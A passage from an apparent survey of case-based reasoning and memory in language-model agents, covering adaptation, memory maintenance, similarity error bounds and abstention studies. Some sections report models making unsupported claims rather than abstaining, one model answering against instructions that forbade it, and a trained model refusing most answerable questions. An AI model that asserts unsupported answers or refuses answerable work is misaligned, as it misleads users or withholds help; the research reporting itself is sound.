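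Watson and Marir write that an ideal set of adaptation rules would be "strong enough to generate complete solutions from scratch". A developer with such rules would have much less need for cases. According to Muñoz-Avila and Cox, when a planner has a complete theory of its subject, its cases only help it search faster, and when it has no theory, the cases have to supply the knowledge. Developers mostly turned to case-based reasoning because they had no complete theory, so they were also short of the knowledge that adaptation requires.

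### Chains of small changes

A system with too few rules can try to combine them. Leake and Ye, in *Learning to Improve Efficiency for Adaptation Paths*, give the example of a cook who has a recipe for ordinary pancakes and wants buttermilk pancakes, but has no buttermilk. One rule replaces the milk with buttermilk, and a second replaces the buttermilk with milk and vinegar. The cook needs both rules to solve the problem.

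Leake and Ye tested chains of this kind on car prices, using a program called ROAD and data on 193 cars. ROAD made its rules by comparing pairs of cars. If one car had a bigger engine than another and cost $2,000 more, for example, the rule would add $2,000 whenever a new car differed from the retrieved one in the same way. To imitate unfamiliar problems, Leake and Ye removed the cars most similar to the one ROAD had to price. Using up to ten rules in a row, ROAD gave estimates that were off by an average of 27.5% with the 25 most similar cars removed and 48.1% with the 150 most similar removed.

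Ye's thesis compares chains of rules with single rules on the same cars. When each rule recorded every difference between the two cars behind it, chains of up to nine rules gave lower errors than a single rule. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant once more than 75 of the nearest cars had been removed, which is where help was most needed. When the rules recorded only half of the differences, a single rule did better than a chain. These looser rules applied in more situations, so the average chain grew from 2.5 steps to 7.3, and each step added error.

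One remedy that helped a good deal was to replace the imaginary car ROAD had constructed after several steps with the most similar real car in the case base, and continue from there. With this remedy and five starting cars instead of one, ROAD clearly outperformed a single rule applied to a single car, though some of that gain probably came from averaging five estimates. Because the remedy works by going back to retrieval, it depends on having real cases somewhere between the old problem and the new one.

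Ye also trained neural networks to adapt retrieved answers, but this sometimes made the answers worse. Ye attributes this to training the retriever and the adapter separately, so that the retriever could return a similar case that was hard to adapt, and the adapter was trained on random pairs of cases rather than similar ones.

### Retrieval without adaptation in language models

The history of case-based reasoning suggests that a language model with an excellent retriever will still fail on new problems if nothing in the system can adapt the solutions it retrieves. Two early designs provide a test of this claim.

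The first is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2020). It stores a large number of contexts, or stretches of existing text, each with the word that came next. Given a new context x, it finds the k nearest stored contexts and lets each one vote for the word that followed it, with closer contexts counting for more. It then mixes the result with the ordinary prediction:

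p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here y is a candidate for the next word, p_kNN is its share of the neighbors' votes, p_LM is its probability from the language model alone, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbors count. Suppose the model alone gives the word "drum" a probability of 0.2, the neighbors give it 0.6, and λ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.3.

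The method improved a model's predictions of Wikipedia text without further training. It reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 points to 15.79, a record at the time. But the neighbors can vote only for words that followed them in the stored text. In case-based reasoning terms, this is null adaptation with a weighted vote. If an answer requires combining facts from two passages, there may be no stored context followed by that answer.

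Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found this weakness in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. kNN-LMs did well on tasks where recognizing a pattern in the input was enough to answer, but struggled when they had to combine several pieces of information. The failures continued even when the experimenters made retrieval perfect, so a better search would not have fixed them.

RETRO, DeepMind's 2021 model, had more opportunity to adapt. It fetched passages from a very large database and fed them into the network itself, which could in principle use them in any way it had learned. It matched models many times its size. In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) found that the gains came largely from tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both the database and the test text. Much of the benefit was therefore available by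 copying, although some researchers had taken RETRO's performance as a sign that it was generalizing from what it retrieved.

Both results fit the prediction, but they come from older systems and do not settle what current ones can do. kNN-LM's formula rules out adapting the neighbors' words, so the experiment confirms a limit of the design. RETRO was tested on predicting text, and when a passage appears almost word for word in the database, copying it is the right thing to do. The result does not show that RETRO could not have adapted a passage if the task had required it.

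### Can a language model supply the missing knowledge?

The best reason to expect today's agents to do better than the old systems is that they can adapt solutions using everyday causal knowledge. Leake and colleagues had to build a memory search to find a replacement for the students' union. A current language model can suggest the parents as a replacement straight away, and can also explain why broccoli goes soggy in a wet pan. It learned much of this knowledge from text, without anyone writing rules for a particular mill or kitchen. If the old systems failed because they lacked such knowledge, their record is a poor guide to systems that have it.

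Memento, the agent with the growing case bank, is built on this idea. It relies on its language model, not hand-written rules, to adapt old solutions. Its gain on out-of-distribution tasks is encouraging, because a store of precedents might easily have hurt performance on unfamiliar questions. Memento compares the agent with and without its case memory, so the improvement does not come only from a strong language model.

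But the new tasks were fairly close to the old ones. They came from three collections of questions, MusiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA, that had not supplied any cases. Their questions, like those in the case bank, are about facts that an agent can look up. A plan such as "find the director of the film, then find where that person was born" works for a different film with the same structure. Memento's results therefore show that precedents help across similar collections of questions, but not how much the model had to adapt those precedents or whether it could adapt a plan to a different kind of task.

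A better test would use precedents that are relevant but wrong in one known respect, like the recipe that cooks the broccoli with the beef. A model that can adapt should do better with such a precedent than with none, while a model that copies should do worse and make mistakes that match the precedent. Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiment with made-up word endings was a small version of this test. Some models applied the rule and others copied, so having a language model in the system does not guarantee adaptation.

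Experiments by Xiao and colleagues on competition mathematics suggest a reason. Their small model could solve many of the problems alone, but well-chosen worked solutions made it less accurate until it was trained to use them. It apparently lacked the skill of using the solution to one problem to solve another. Ye's neural networks had a similar problem, and in both cases it mattered whether the part that used the precedent had been trained on the kind of precedent it would receive. Builders of case-based agents can provide that training, but the benefit may not extend to kinds of precedent that the training left out.

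Case-based agents face this problem even when they keep better records. Springdrift, a 2026 design, takes into account whether earlier uses of a stored item succeeded. This can help an agent choose a precedent, but the language model still has to determine what to change in it.

If the language model does supply most of the knowledge, Muñoz-Avila and Cox's argument about complete theories applies to it too. The better a model can solve a problem from scratch, the less its cases should add. Xiao and colleagues' results are a first check on this. Training with precedents added 4.1 points for the smaller of their two models and only 2.6 for the larger, but the larger model had fewer errors left to correct, and the precedents removed about 7% of the remaining errors in both. Two small models are not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

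Current agents also lack a simulation like CHEF's, which followed the same rules as its explanations. A language model's explanation of why a plan failed may be fluent but wrong. A coding agent can partly make up for this by running its program and reading the error messages, which serve roughly the same purpose as CHEF's simulated kitchen. An agent that drafts a legal letter or a disaster plan has no such quick test, so it is more likely to stop at a superficial fix.

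Finally, adaptation depends on what the old solution was for. CHEF could remove the liquid from the pan because Hammond's list of goals showed that it was unwanted. DIAL's factory plan included notifying the union but didn't record which part of the union's relationship to the workers mattered, so DIAL's choice of a substitute depended on a guess. If the union mattered because it looked after the people who were ill, the parents are a good substitute. If it mattered because it could put pressure on the owners of the building, the teachers' union might be a better one. A language model can make either substitution well, but it may select the wrong purpose and address a well-written letter to the wrong people.

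## What happens when a system stores and reuses its own past decisions?

López de Mántaras and colleagues recount that developers who ran case-based systems for a long time found that storing every solved problem could do harm. Researchers had expected the retain step, in which the printer desk stored its scratched-drum case, to make these systems better with use.

A new case can save adaptation work, because it may be closer to a future problem than any stored case, but it also lengthens every search. As a case base grows, new cases overlap more with old ones, so each saves less work than the last. Past a certain size, an extra case adds more search time than it saves in adaptation. This is the utility problem, which Minton described in 1990 in programs that learned rules to speed up their own work but ended up spending more time checking the rules than the rules saved.

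Faster computers have made search time less of a concern, but storing more cases can also reduce accuracy. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of agents that build libraries of reusable procedures, reports that retrieval repeatedly gets worse once a library reaches a moderate size. Better organization delays the decline, but nobody has shown that it prevents the decline in general.

Mistaken cases cause trouble in a collection of any size, because a system that answers from the nearest case will repeat its mistake for every problem close to it. Researchers in pattern recognition have had methods for removing suspect examples since 1972. These methods typically delete examples whose labels disagree with their neighbors'. At the printer desk, such a method might delete the scratched-drum case, since all the similar cases list the cartridge as the cause.

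Other cases are correct when stored but become wrong later. Wilson (2001), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, gives the example of someone who uses last year's tax return as a guide to this year's, unaware that the tax code has changed. Nothing in the old return shows that it is out of date.

### Which cases can a system afford to lose?

An obvious remedy is to delete the cases that contribute least. Minton's formula for rules estimates this from how often the system uses an item, how much time it saves on average, and how long it takes to check:

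utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − cost of checking

Minton's programs could delete any rule safely, because they could still solve every problem from scratch, only more slowly. Many case-based systems have no such fallback. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) therefore proposed judging a case by which problems the system could not solve without it.

They define the coverage of a case as the set of problems that the system can solve with it. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can provide a solution to it. Nobody can list every future problem, so Smyth and Keane let the stored cases stand in for them. For a case c in a case base C:

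Coverage(c) = {c′ in C : the system can adapt c to solve the problem in c′}

Reachability(c) = {c′ in C : the system can adapt c′ to solve the problem in c}

Suppose the printer desk has only five cases. Case A fully explains how to fix stains, while case B is a short note that applies to just one old printer model.

| Case | Coverage | Reachability | If the desk deletes only this case |
|---|---|---|---|
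| A: stains, full explanation | A, B | A | It can no longer solve A |
| B: stains, one old model | B | A, B | It loses nothing |
| C: smoking printer | C | C | It can no longer solve C |
| D: jam in the upper tray | D, E | D, E | It loses nothing |
| E: jam in the lower tray | D, E | D, E | It loses nothing |

Smyth and Keane call A and C pivotal cases, because no other case can solve their problems. B is an auxiliary case, since A covers everything that B does. D and E form a support group, from which the desk can delete either case but not both. Their policy deletes auxiliary cases first, then members of support groups, and pivotal cases last. (They also define spanning cases, which link areas that other cases cover, but the case base they tested had none.)

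Minton's formula can lead to the opposite choices. Suppose case C applies to one call in a thousand and saves 20 minutes, an average of 0.02 minutes per call. If checking it takes 0.03 minutes per call, its utility is −0.01 and the desk deletes it. Case B applies to one call in 20 and saves two minutes, an average of 0.1 minutes per call. With the same checking time, its utility is 0.07, so the desk keeps it even though case A makes it redundant.

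Smyth and Keane tested the policies on a program that valued houses. It began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and learned new ones up to a limit of 75. With their policy, it could still solve all the test problems at the end. With Minton's formula, which deletes cases by measured usefulness, it could solve only 80% of them, compared with 86% when cases were deleted at random.

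Smyth and Keane acknowledge that their policy depends on the stored cases being a fair sample of future problems. If the problems change, a case that looked redundant may become the only useful one. A later paper, *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining*, shows that the policy is also sensitive to noisy cases. This is probably because a mistaken case often has a solution that no other case can produce, so the policy protects it as pivotal. An isolated case may be an error or the only record of a rare fault, so someone has to check whether its solution works.

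By 2001 the field regarded this checking as a permanent task. One group of researchers extended the usual four steps with a review step to monitor the quality of the case base and a restore step to repair it.

### Agents that follow their own records

If these lessons carry over to language-model agents, an agent that stores everything it does should perform worse than one that stores only what worked. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans the next three seconds of a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a network of devices. Each agent retrieved one to four records of past tasks to guide each new task.

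Every agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding to memory. The strict rule stored only results that passed a comparison with the correct answer, a check that stood in for a human reviewer.

| What the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
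| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and the difference was clear for the first two. EHRAgent was about three times as accurate with strict selection as when it stored everything, although it kept fewer than half as many records. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed similar trends on the driving task.

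The strict rule uses the correct answers, which few real agents have. The third row is closer to ordinary use, and its results are mixed. Approval by a language model helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver did worse with it than with a fixed memory.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tended to closely resemble the output in that record. This correlation alone is weak evidence for their explanation, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Both similarity measures are also running averages, which can rise together as the memory fills.

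A further test gives better evidence that bad records cause bad results. The researchers gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced its own recorded paths with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over more tasks, as expected if each mistake made later ones more likely, but the gap closed under strict selection.

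Xiong and colleagues also tested a shift in tasks by sorting those of EHRAgent and AgentDriver into three clusters of similar tasks and presenting one cluster after another. Agents with strict selection performed nearly as well as they had without the shift, and AgentDriver sometimes did better. However, the strict check ran throughout, so each agent quickly collected verified records of the new tasks, and the correct answers did not change. The test shows that an agent can adjust to new tasks when it gets reliable feedback, but not how well it handles the first few or what happens when its old answers become wrong.

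### How a deleted rule can come back

Many agents also store rules and summaries that they draw from their records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake in such a rule could outlast the rule. Suppose a help-desk agent stores the rule that black stains always come from the cartridge. It then recommends a new cartridge for every black stain, and its records fill up with cartridge replacements. None of them mentions the drum, because the agent never suggested checking it. An engineer notices the bad rule and deletes it, but the next time the agent summarizes its records, it finds a cartridge replacement for every stain and writes the rule again.

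Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, and break down the chance of it happening in one round of rule-writing:

P(a faulty rule enters memory this way) = q · α · η

Here q is the chance that the agent writes a new rule from records it made while it could see a faulty rule, α is the chance that the new rule is faulty if so, and η is the chance that a faulty new rule gets past any screening. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, one round in ten adds a faulty rule in this way. Deleting the old rule may not reduce q, because the records made with it remain. An engineer could reduce q by excluding those records, or η by screening new rules more carefully.

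The evidence that this loop occurs in practice is weaker than the argument for it. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks. Their descendants would then also be retrieved for tasks that fail more often, even if they had inherited no error.

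A more controlled experiment, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), shows how an error spreads through an agent's notes. A model kept a running ledger and, at each step, compressed its work into a short note for the next. The researchers planted one wrong subtotal at the start. In the longest chains, about seven of the eight later steps were wrong, compared with none in the same chains without the planted error. Supplying the correct figure at that point repaired almost none of the damage, because the notes no longer contained the entries needed to recalculate the total. When the notes gave priority to the original entries, the model could correct itself almost completely, until the entries no longer fitted in the space allowed.

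### Episodes, rules and fresh guidance

Keeping the original records therefore seems safer than keeping only conclusions. Wang and colleagues compared the two on household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, all in text. Three models each practiced for ten rounds, adding to their memories, and then attempted new tasks with those memories frozen.

One version of the agent stored episodes, meaning its actions, what it observed and whether it succeeded. Another stored rules and summaries, and a third stored both. The fourth stored only episodes but could use them to write guidance for the current task, and it discarded that guidance afterwards. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and task type.

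| What the agent stores | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Episodes, rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Episodes | 53.5% |
| Episodes, with fresh guidance for each task | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none, so the paper's title is too strong. But stored rules did worse than plain episodes in seven of the nine combinations, and adding rules to the episodes also lowered success in seven. The agent with fresh guidance also had the advantage of learning from past results when to write guidance and what kind to write. In a narrower comparison, the agent could write guidance in both conditions but kept it afterwards in only one. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

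Fresh guidance probably helps because the agent writes it after seeing the new problem. An agent that writes a rule in advance has to guess which details will matter later, as did the people who chose index terms for cases. Case-based reasoning avoids some of this guessing by keeping the case and generalizing only when a problem arrives.

Other studies from 2026 also found that summarizing can make good records less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their past episodes into lessons. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on 19 visual puzzles, all of which it had solved without memory. One cause was that agents drew lessons from groups of episodes that had no real structure in common. On a shopping task, raw episodes remained useful as the memory grew, while the condensed versions got worse.

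However, concrete records can also fail badly. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science task that an agent could solve without memory. When the agent had a store of past procedures, it retrieved one for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it word for word, and received a large penalty. Abstract advice was safer in these tests but less helpful. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise cites evidence that raw episodes harmed performance on new tasks where abstract lessons did not.

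*STRATA*'s remedy is to link experiences that look alike but call for opposite actions, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. These links resemble the ones PROTOS stored between easily confused diagnoses. When a general rule placed the links, the score on the science tasks rose from 78.7 to 96.7. How reliably the agent acted on the warnings depended on the underlying model.

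### What maintenance can repair

Removing bad records works well when the agent can reliably recognize them. Xiong and colleagues deleted any record that an agent had retrieved more than a set number of times with poor average results. With the strict check, this raised CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the same policy lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model's misjudgments led the agent to discard useful records.

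They also tried deleting records that an agent had rarely or never retrieved recently. This is close to what Smyth and Keane warned against, but it did little harm. EHRAgent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302 while its accuracy stayed at about 39%. This may be partly because a language model can often solve a problem without a precedent, so losing a record does less harm than it did in the house-valuation program. But average accuracy would hide the loss of a few records that matter only for rare tasks.

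Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that some agents need little memory maintenance. An agent using GPT-5-mini solved an average of 97.5 out of 100 household tasks with an unlimited memory and 86 with none. Several simple ways of limiting the memory to 50 records did about as well as keeping everything, and the growing memory did not hurt the agent's performance.

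Reddy then added three fake failed attempts after every real record. In the unlimited memory, the share of retrieved records that were relevant successes fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, although the retrieved records looked very similar to the new task. With a policy that scored records partly by past success, the share stayed at about 17%. Still, the agent solved 95 tasks with the unlimited memory and 97 with the scored one, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. Reddy also notes that the scoring was designed to reject exactly this kind of fake record. The results suggest that a capable model can tolerate many bad records on easy tasks, which is better than expected from the history of case-based systems.

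Deletion is riskier when the agent has to guess which records are out of date. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested three models that discarded facts labeled as stale. Discarding them raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when the labels were perfect, but lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable labels tested. Wrongly discarding a fact that the question depended on did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one, so Vinayaka recommends keeping everything unless someone has measured the risk on similar data.

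Sometimes a better repair is to replace a fixed value in the record with one that must be supplied each time. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Claude Opus 5 through a game in which one control works in mirror image, and its direction reverses between levels. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into the next level. It could not have found the mistake in the first level's log, because the direction was correct there. In two runs, the agent solved the problem by rewriting its program to take the direction as a setting, but only after the old value had failed.

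Even accurate and relevant records can hurt an agent that does not need them. *REM* (2026) gave five models notes from past work on fixing software. The three weaker models gained between 1.0 and 4.1 percentage points from the main version of the notes. The two strongest did worse with every version, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. An idealized version of the notes produced the same pattern, so poor retrieval was not the cause. The researchers think the notes displaced reasoning that would have found the fault without them. Each model was run only once in this comparison, but the result fits the argument that cases add less when a system can solve the problem from scratch, and goes further because here they did harm.

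Maintenance also works only on cases a system has already stored. If the printer desk has never had a case about a smoking printer, correcting or deleting other cases will not add one.

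## How far from its stored cases can a precedent matcher be trusted, and can it tell?

A case-based printer help desk with no case about a smoking printer will still retrieve a case, because one is always the nearest. The advice can be worse the farther that case is from the new problem, and the faster the right answer changes as the problem changes.

### Distance and error

Consider a program that values a house by copying the price of the most similar house in its case base. Suppose the houses in a town differ only in size, and each square meter changes the right price by at most $3,000. If the nearest stored house is 10 square meters larger than the new one, copying its price gives an error of at most $30,000.

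The same reasoning works for any problem. Let f(x) be the right answer to a new problem x, f(c) the right answer to the stored problem c, and d the distance between the two problems. If the right answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, then copying gives an error of at most L times d:

|f(x) − f(c)| ≤ L · d

The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller. It also assumes that the stored answer is correct and that the program copies it unchanged. Adapting the answer can reduce or increase the error at the same distance, depending on how well the program does it.

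The number of stored cases needed to keep d small grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and a designer wants every possible problem to have a stored case within 0.1 of it on every feature. With one feature, five cases are enough, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With two features, the designer needs every combination of those five values, or 25 cases. Three features take 125 cases (5³), and ten take about 9.8 million (5¹⁰).

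The count assumes that problems can turn up anywhere. Real problems cluster (big houses tend to have more bedrooms, for example), so a much smaller case base can cover the common ones. But that smaller case base has its largest gaps around unusual problems.

The designer also has to find out how quickly the right answer changes as problems become less similar. Hüllermeier's *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles* estimates this from the stored cases. For each level of similarity between problems, a "similarity profile" gives the lowest similarity between their solutions. If problems that are 0.9 similar always have solutions at least 0.8 similar, a stored case that is 0.9 similar to the new problem rules out every solution less than 0.8 similar to its own. The candidates are the solutions that no stored case rules out.

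In the worst case, the profile is zero everywhere, and the similarity of two problems gives no information about their solutions. Hüllermeier writes that this rarely happens in practice. But a single pair of similar problems with very different solutions is enough to lower the profile at that level of similarity. In a standard data set about cars, a fairly small number of such pairs lowered much of the profile.

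A real system has to estimate the profile from the pairs it has seen, so it may wrongly rule out the right solution. Hüllermeier proves that the chance of this is at most

2m / (1 + n)

where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of similarity bands in the estimated profile. With 25 cases and five bands, the limit is 10/26, or 38%. In simulations with a simple curve, the actual rate was only a little over 10%.

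This limit holds even if the similarity measure is poor. A poor measure produces a larger set of candidates, which shows the user that the stored cases do not determine the answer. But the proof assumes that new problems come from the same source as the stored ones, so the limit is not guaranteed if new problems come from a different source.

### What more cases can guarantee

The best-known theorem about copying the nearest case has the same restriction. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied problems with two possible answers. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with the available features. As the number of stored cases grows without limit, the error rate of copying the nearest one, R_NN, satisfies

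R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

To see where the upper limit comes from, suppose that among printers with identical symptoms, the cartridge is at fault in 90% and the drum in 10%. The best policy is always to blame the cartridge, which is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the diagnosis from the nearest case is wrong whenever the old and new printers have different faults, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. This is just under the limit of twice the best policy's error rate.

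*On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) restates the setting, in which the new problem and the stored cases are independent draws from the same distribution. This is why the nearest case eventually gets close. If the old printers never smoked, storing another million calls about them won't bring any case closer to the call about the smoking one. The theorem also describes a limit without specifying how many cases it takes to get near it.

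Faltings (1997), in *Probabilistic indexing for case-based prediction*, argues more broadly that probability theory guarantees the similarity assumption is correct on average, whatever the distributions involved, although it can be wrong in particular instances.

Average accuracy does not show which answers are wrong or how much the errors matter. If the printer desk handles 998 routine calls correctly and gives bad advice about two smoking printers, it is still right 99.8% of the time. The average also weights problems by how often they normally occur. Someone looking for a way around a rule will choose unusual problems, so a good average offers little protection against them.

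### When one fact changes the verdict

House prices mostly change gradually with size, but permission often doesn't. Suppose a clinic's software agent receives two requests:

- Send Ana's test results to her brother. Her file shows that she has agreed to this.
- Send Ana's test results to her brother. Her file shows that she has not agreed to this.

The agent should send the results in response to the first request and refuse the second. If "send" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, the right answers differ by 1. If the agent compares 20 facts and measures distance as the share that differ, the requests are 0.05 apart because they differ in one fact. The distance bound can hold for this pair only if L is at least 20. But when L is 20, the bound allows an error of 1 even if only one fact differs, so it cannot rule out either verdict.

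If the agent also compares 180 facts that are the same in both requests, the distance falls to 0.005 and L must be at least 200. Descriptions can share any amount of detail, so no finite L works for all of them. A deadline also rules out a finite L, even without added detail. If Ana's consent expires at midnight, requests just before and just after need opposite answers, however close together they are.

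The agent could weight consent very heavily, which would put the two requests far apart. But another request might depend on whether the patient is a child or whether a court has sealed the file. Someone would have to know in advance which facts can decide a case, which is the indexing problem again.

Case-based reasoning can still be useful when the boundary between verdicts is sharp. Cover and Hart's result allows for such a boundary, provided that problems almost never fall exactly on it. With enough stored requests from both sides, the nearest case will usually have the right verdict. The risk of error is greatest when the case base covers only one side. A clinic might have hundreds of records in which results were sent with consent and none in which consent was refused, so the closest precedent for the second request would be one in which sending the results was correct.

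### Checking that a precedent applies

The simplest way for a system to detect that it has no good precedent is to set a minimum similarity. López de Mántaras and colleagues describe systems that retrieve only cases above such a threshold. At the printer desk, a threshold of 0.8 would accept the cartridge case at its score of 0.83. After the weight on the printer's model went up, the best score was 0.67, so the desk would send the call to a technician.

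How well a threshold works depends on the similarity measure. A threshold set too high rejects useful cases that look different, like the ones from other factory layouts that Déjà Vu could adapt easily. A threshold also does not help with the clinic's second request, which scores 0.95 because it matches the wrong precedent on 19 of 20 facts.

Two systems from the late 1980s and 1990 checked more than the similarity score. One was CASEY, Phyllis Koton's medical diagnosis program, which retrieved a similar patient and then tested whether the causal explanation of that patient's illness also applied to the new patient. López de Mántaras and colleagues write that this often let CASEY explain the new case without using its full causal model.

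Evangelos Simoudis and James Miller developed a method called validated retrieval, which stores each case with a set of tests and their results. The system runs the same tests on the new problem and keeps the old case only if every result matches. At the clinic, one test might be whether the patient has agreed to share the results. The answer was yes in the old case and is no in the new one, so the system would reject the precedent despite its score of 0.95.

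Both checks can therefore handle a sudden change of verdict, which a threshold cannot. If every retrieved case fails, the system also has a clear reason to ask for help. However, someone has to supply the causal model or write the tests, and a test can catch only an exception that its author thought of. A language model could save much of the work by writing tests for each new case, but it might overlook the same exceptions in its tests as in its answers.

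### Do language models notice when the material is insufficient?

A language model in a retrieval system faces a similar decision. If neither the retrieved passages nor its own knowledge can support an answer, it should abstain by saying that it does not know.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated questions whose retrieved passages contained enough information from those whose passages did not. In the second group, models often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Across all questions, adding retrieval reduced abstention from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

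Some of that fall was desirable, because retrieval gave the models answers they had lacked. Even when the passages were insufficient, leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly, sometimes by combining a passage with their own knowledge and sometimes by guessing between two options. A rule of always abstaining in such cases would have lost those correct answers.

A test of abstention therefore needs questions that the model cannot answer from memory either. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built such a test from the computer game Minecraft. They gave 27 models access to the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025, then asked 300 questions about features added later and 700 whose answers were in that version. The table gives averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

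| Retrieval | Correctly abstains | Denies that the new feature exists | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

Here retrieval made the models abstain more. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, while the first column counts them only where abstaining was right, so this is consistent with the earlier result. But when a model could search again after judging the passages insufficient, correct abstention fell by 10 points with almost no gain in accuracy.

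One question was about types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cutoff. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. After searching again, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and described the Magma Cube's three sizes, in effect following the nearest precedent. Thakur and colleagues caution that they cannot isolate why more searching reduced abstention, but even with a single search, abstention fell on average when the search returned ten passages instead of five.

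Familiar scenes had a similar effect. Each question began with a short scene based on the old wiki, such as a player jumping a horse over a fence. These details matched the store but did not help answer the question. Removing the scenes raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved.

Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Training one small model specifically to abstain raised its rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. An agent that refused this often would avoid many bad precedents but would also leave most of the good ones unused.

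Those 27 models did not include the strongest of late 2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Astra and Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, at 11.1 and 10.8 points, and only theirs were statistically significant.

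Astra abstained on 63% of the questions even when the right answer was present, so frequent abstention is poor evidence that a model can tell when an answer is missing. But the questions were specialized, and a model that did not know the right answer could not notice that it was missing. The test also involved no retrieval, so it measures how well models judge their own knowledge more than how they treat a bad precedent.

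### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Models can sometimes recognize that their material is insufficient and still answer. When Joren and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro only to judge whether passages were sufficient, it was right on 93% of 115 difficult examples. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of search agents on multi-step questions, found that when agents produced something like a refusal, they usually gave the right reason. The main difficulty was getting them to commit to not answering.

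*EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out from a few video frames which of two actions came first. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking wrote that no frame showed one of the actions, then answered that the other came first, although its instructions forbade this. Adding evidence of just one action reduced how often models withheld an answer, by 19 to 75 points for nearly all the open models but only 4 to 9 points for the closed ones. The open models seemed to answer when the frames were relevant, even if the frames did not settle the question.

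This suggests checking the material separately before the model writes its answer, much as CASEY checked an old explanation before reusing it. A check made after the answer is written may not work. In a test with invented news stories, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) found that four methods that read the generated answer could barely distinguish sufficient from insufficient passages, scoring 0.503 to 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. Joren and colleagues combined a separate judgment of sufficiency with the model's confidence in its answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised accuracy by up to about 10% compared with using confidence alone, though it made no difference in some settings.

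A simpler remedy is to tell the model to stay within its material. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied notes that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the notes and point out any gaps reduced this to zero. A stricter judge put the figures at 85% and 2%. The pilot had only 30 cases, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

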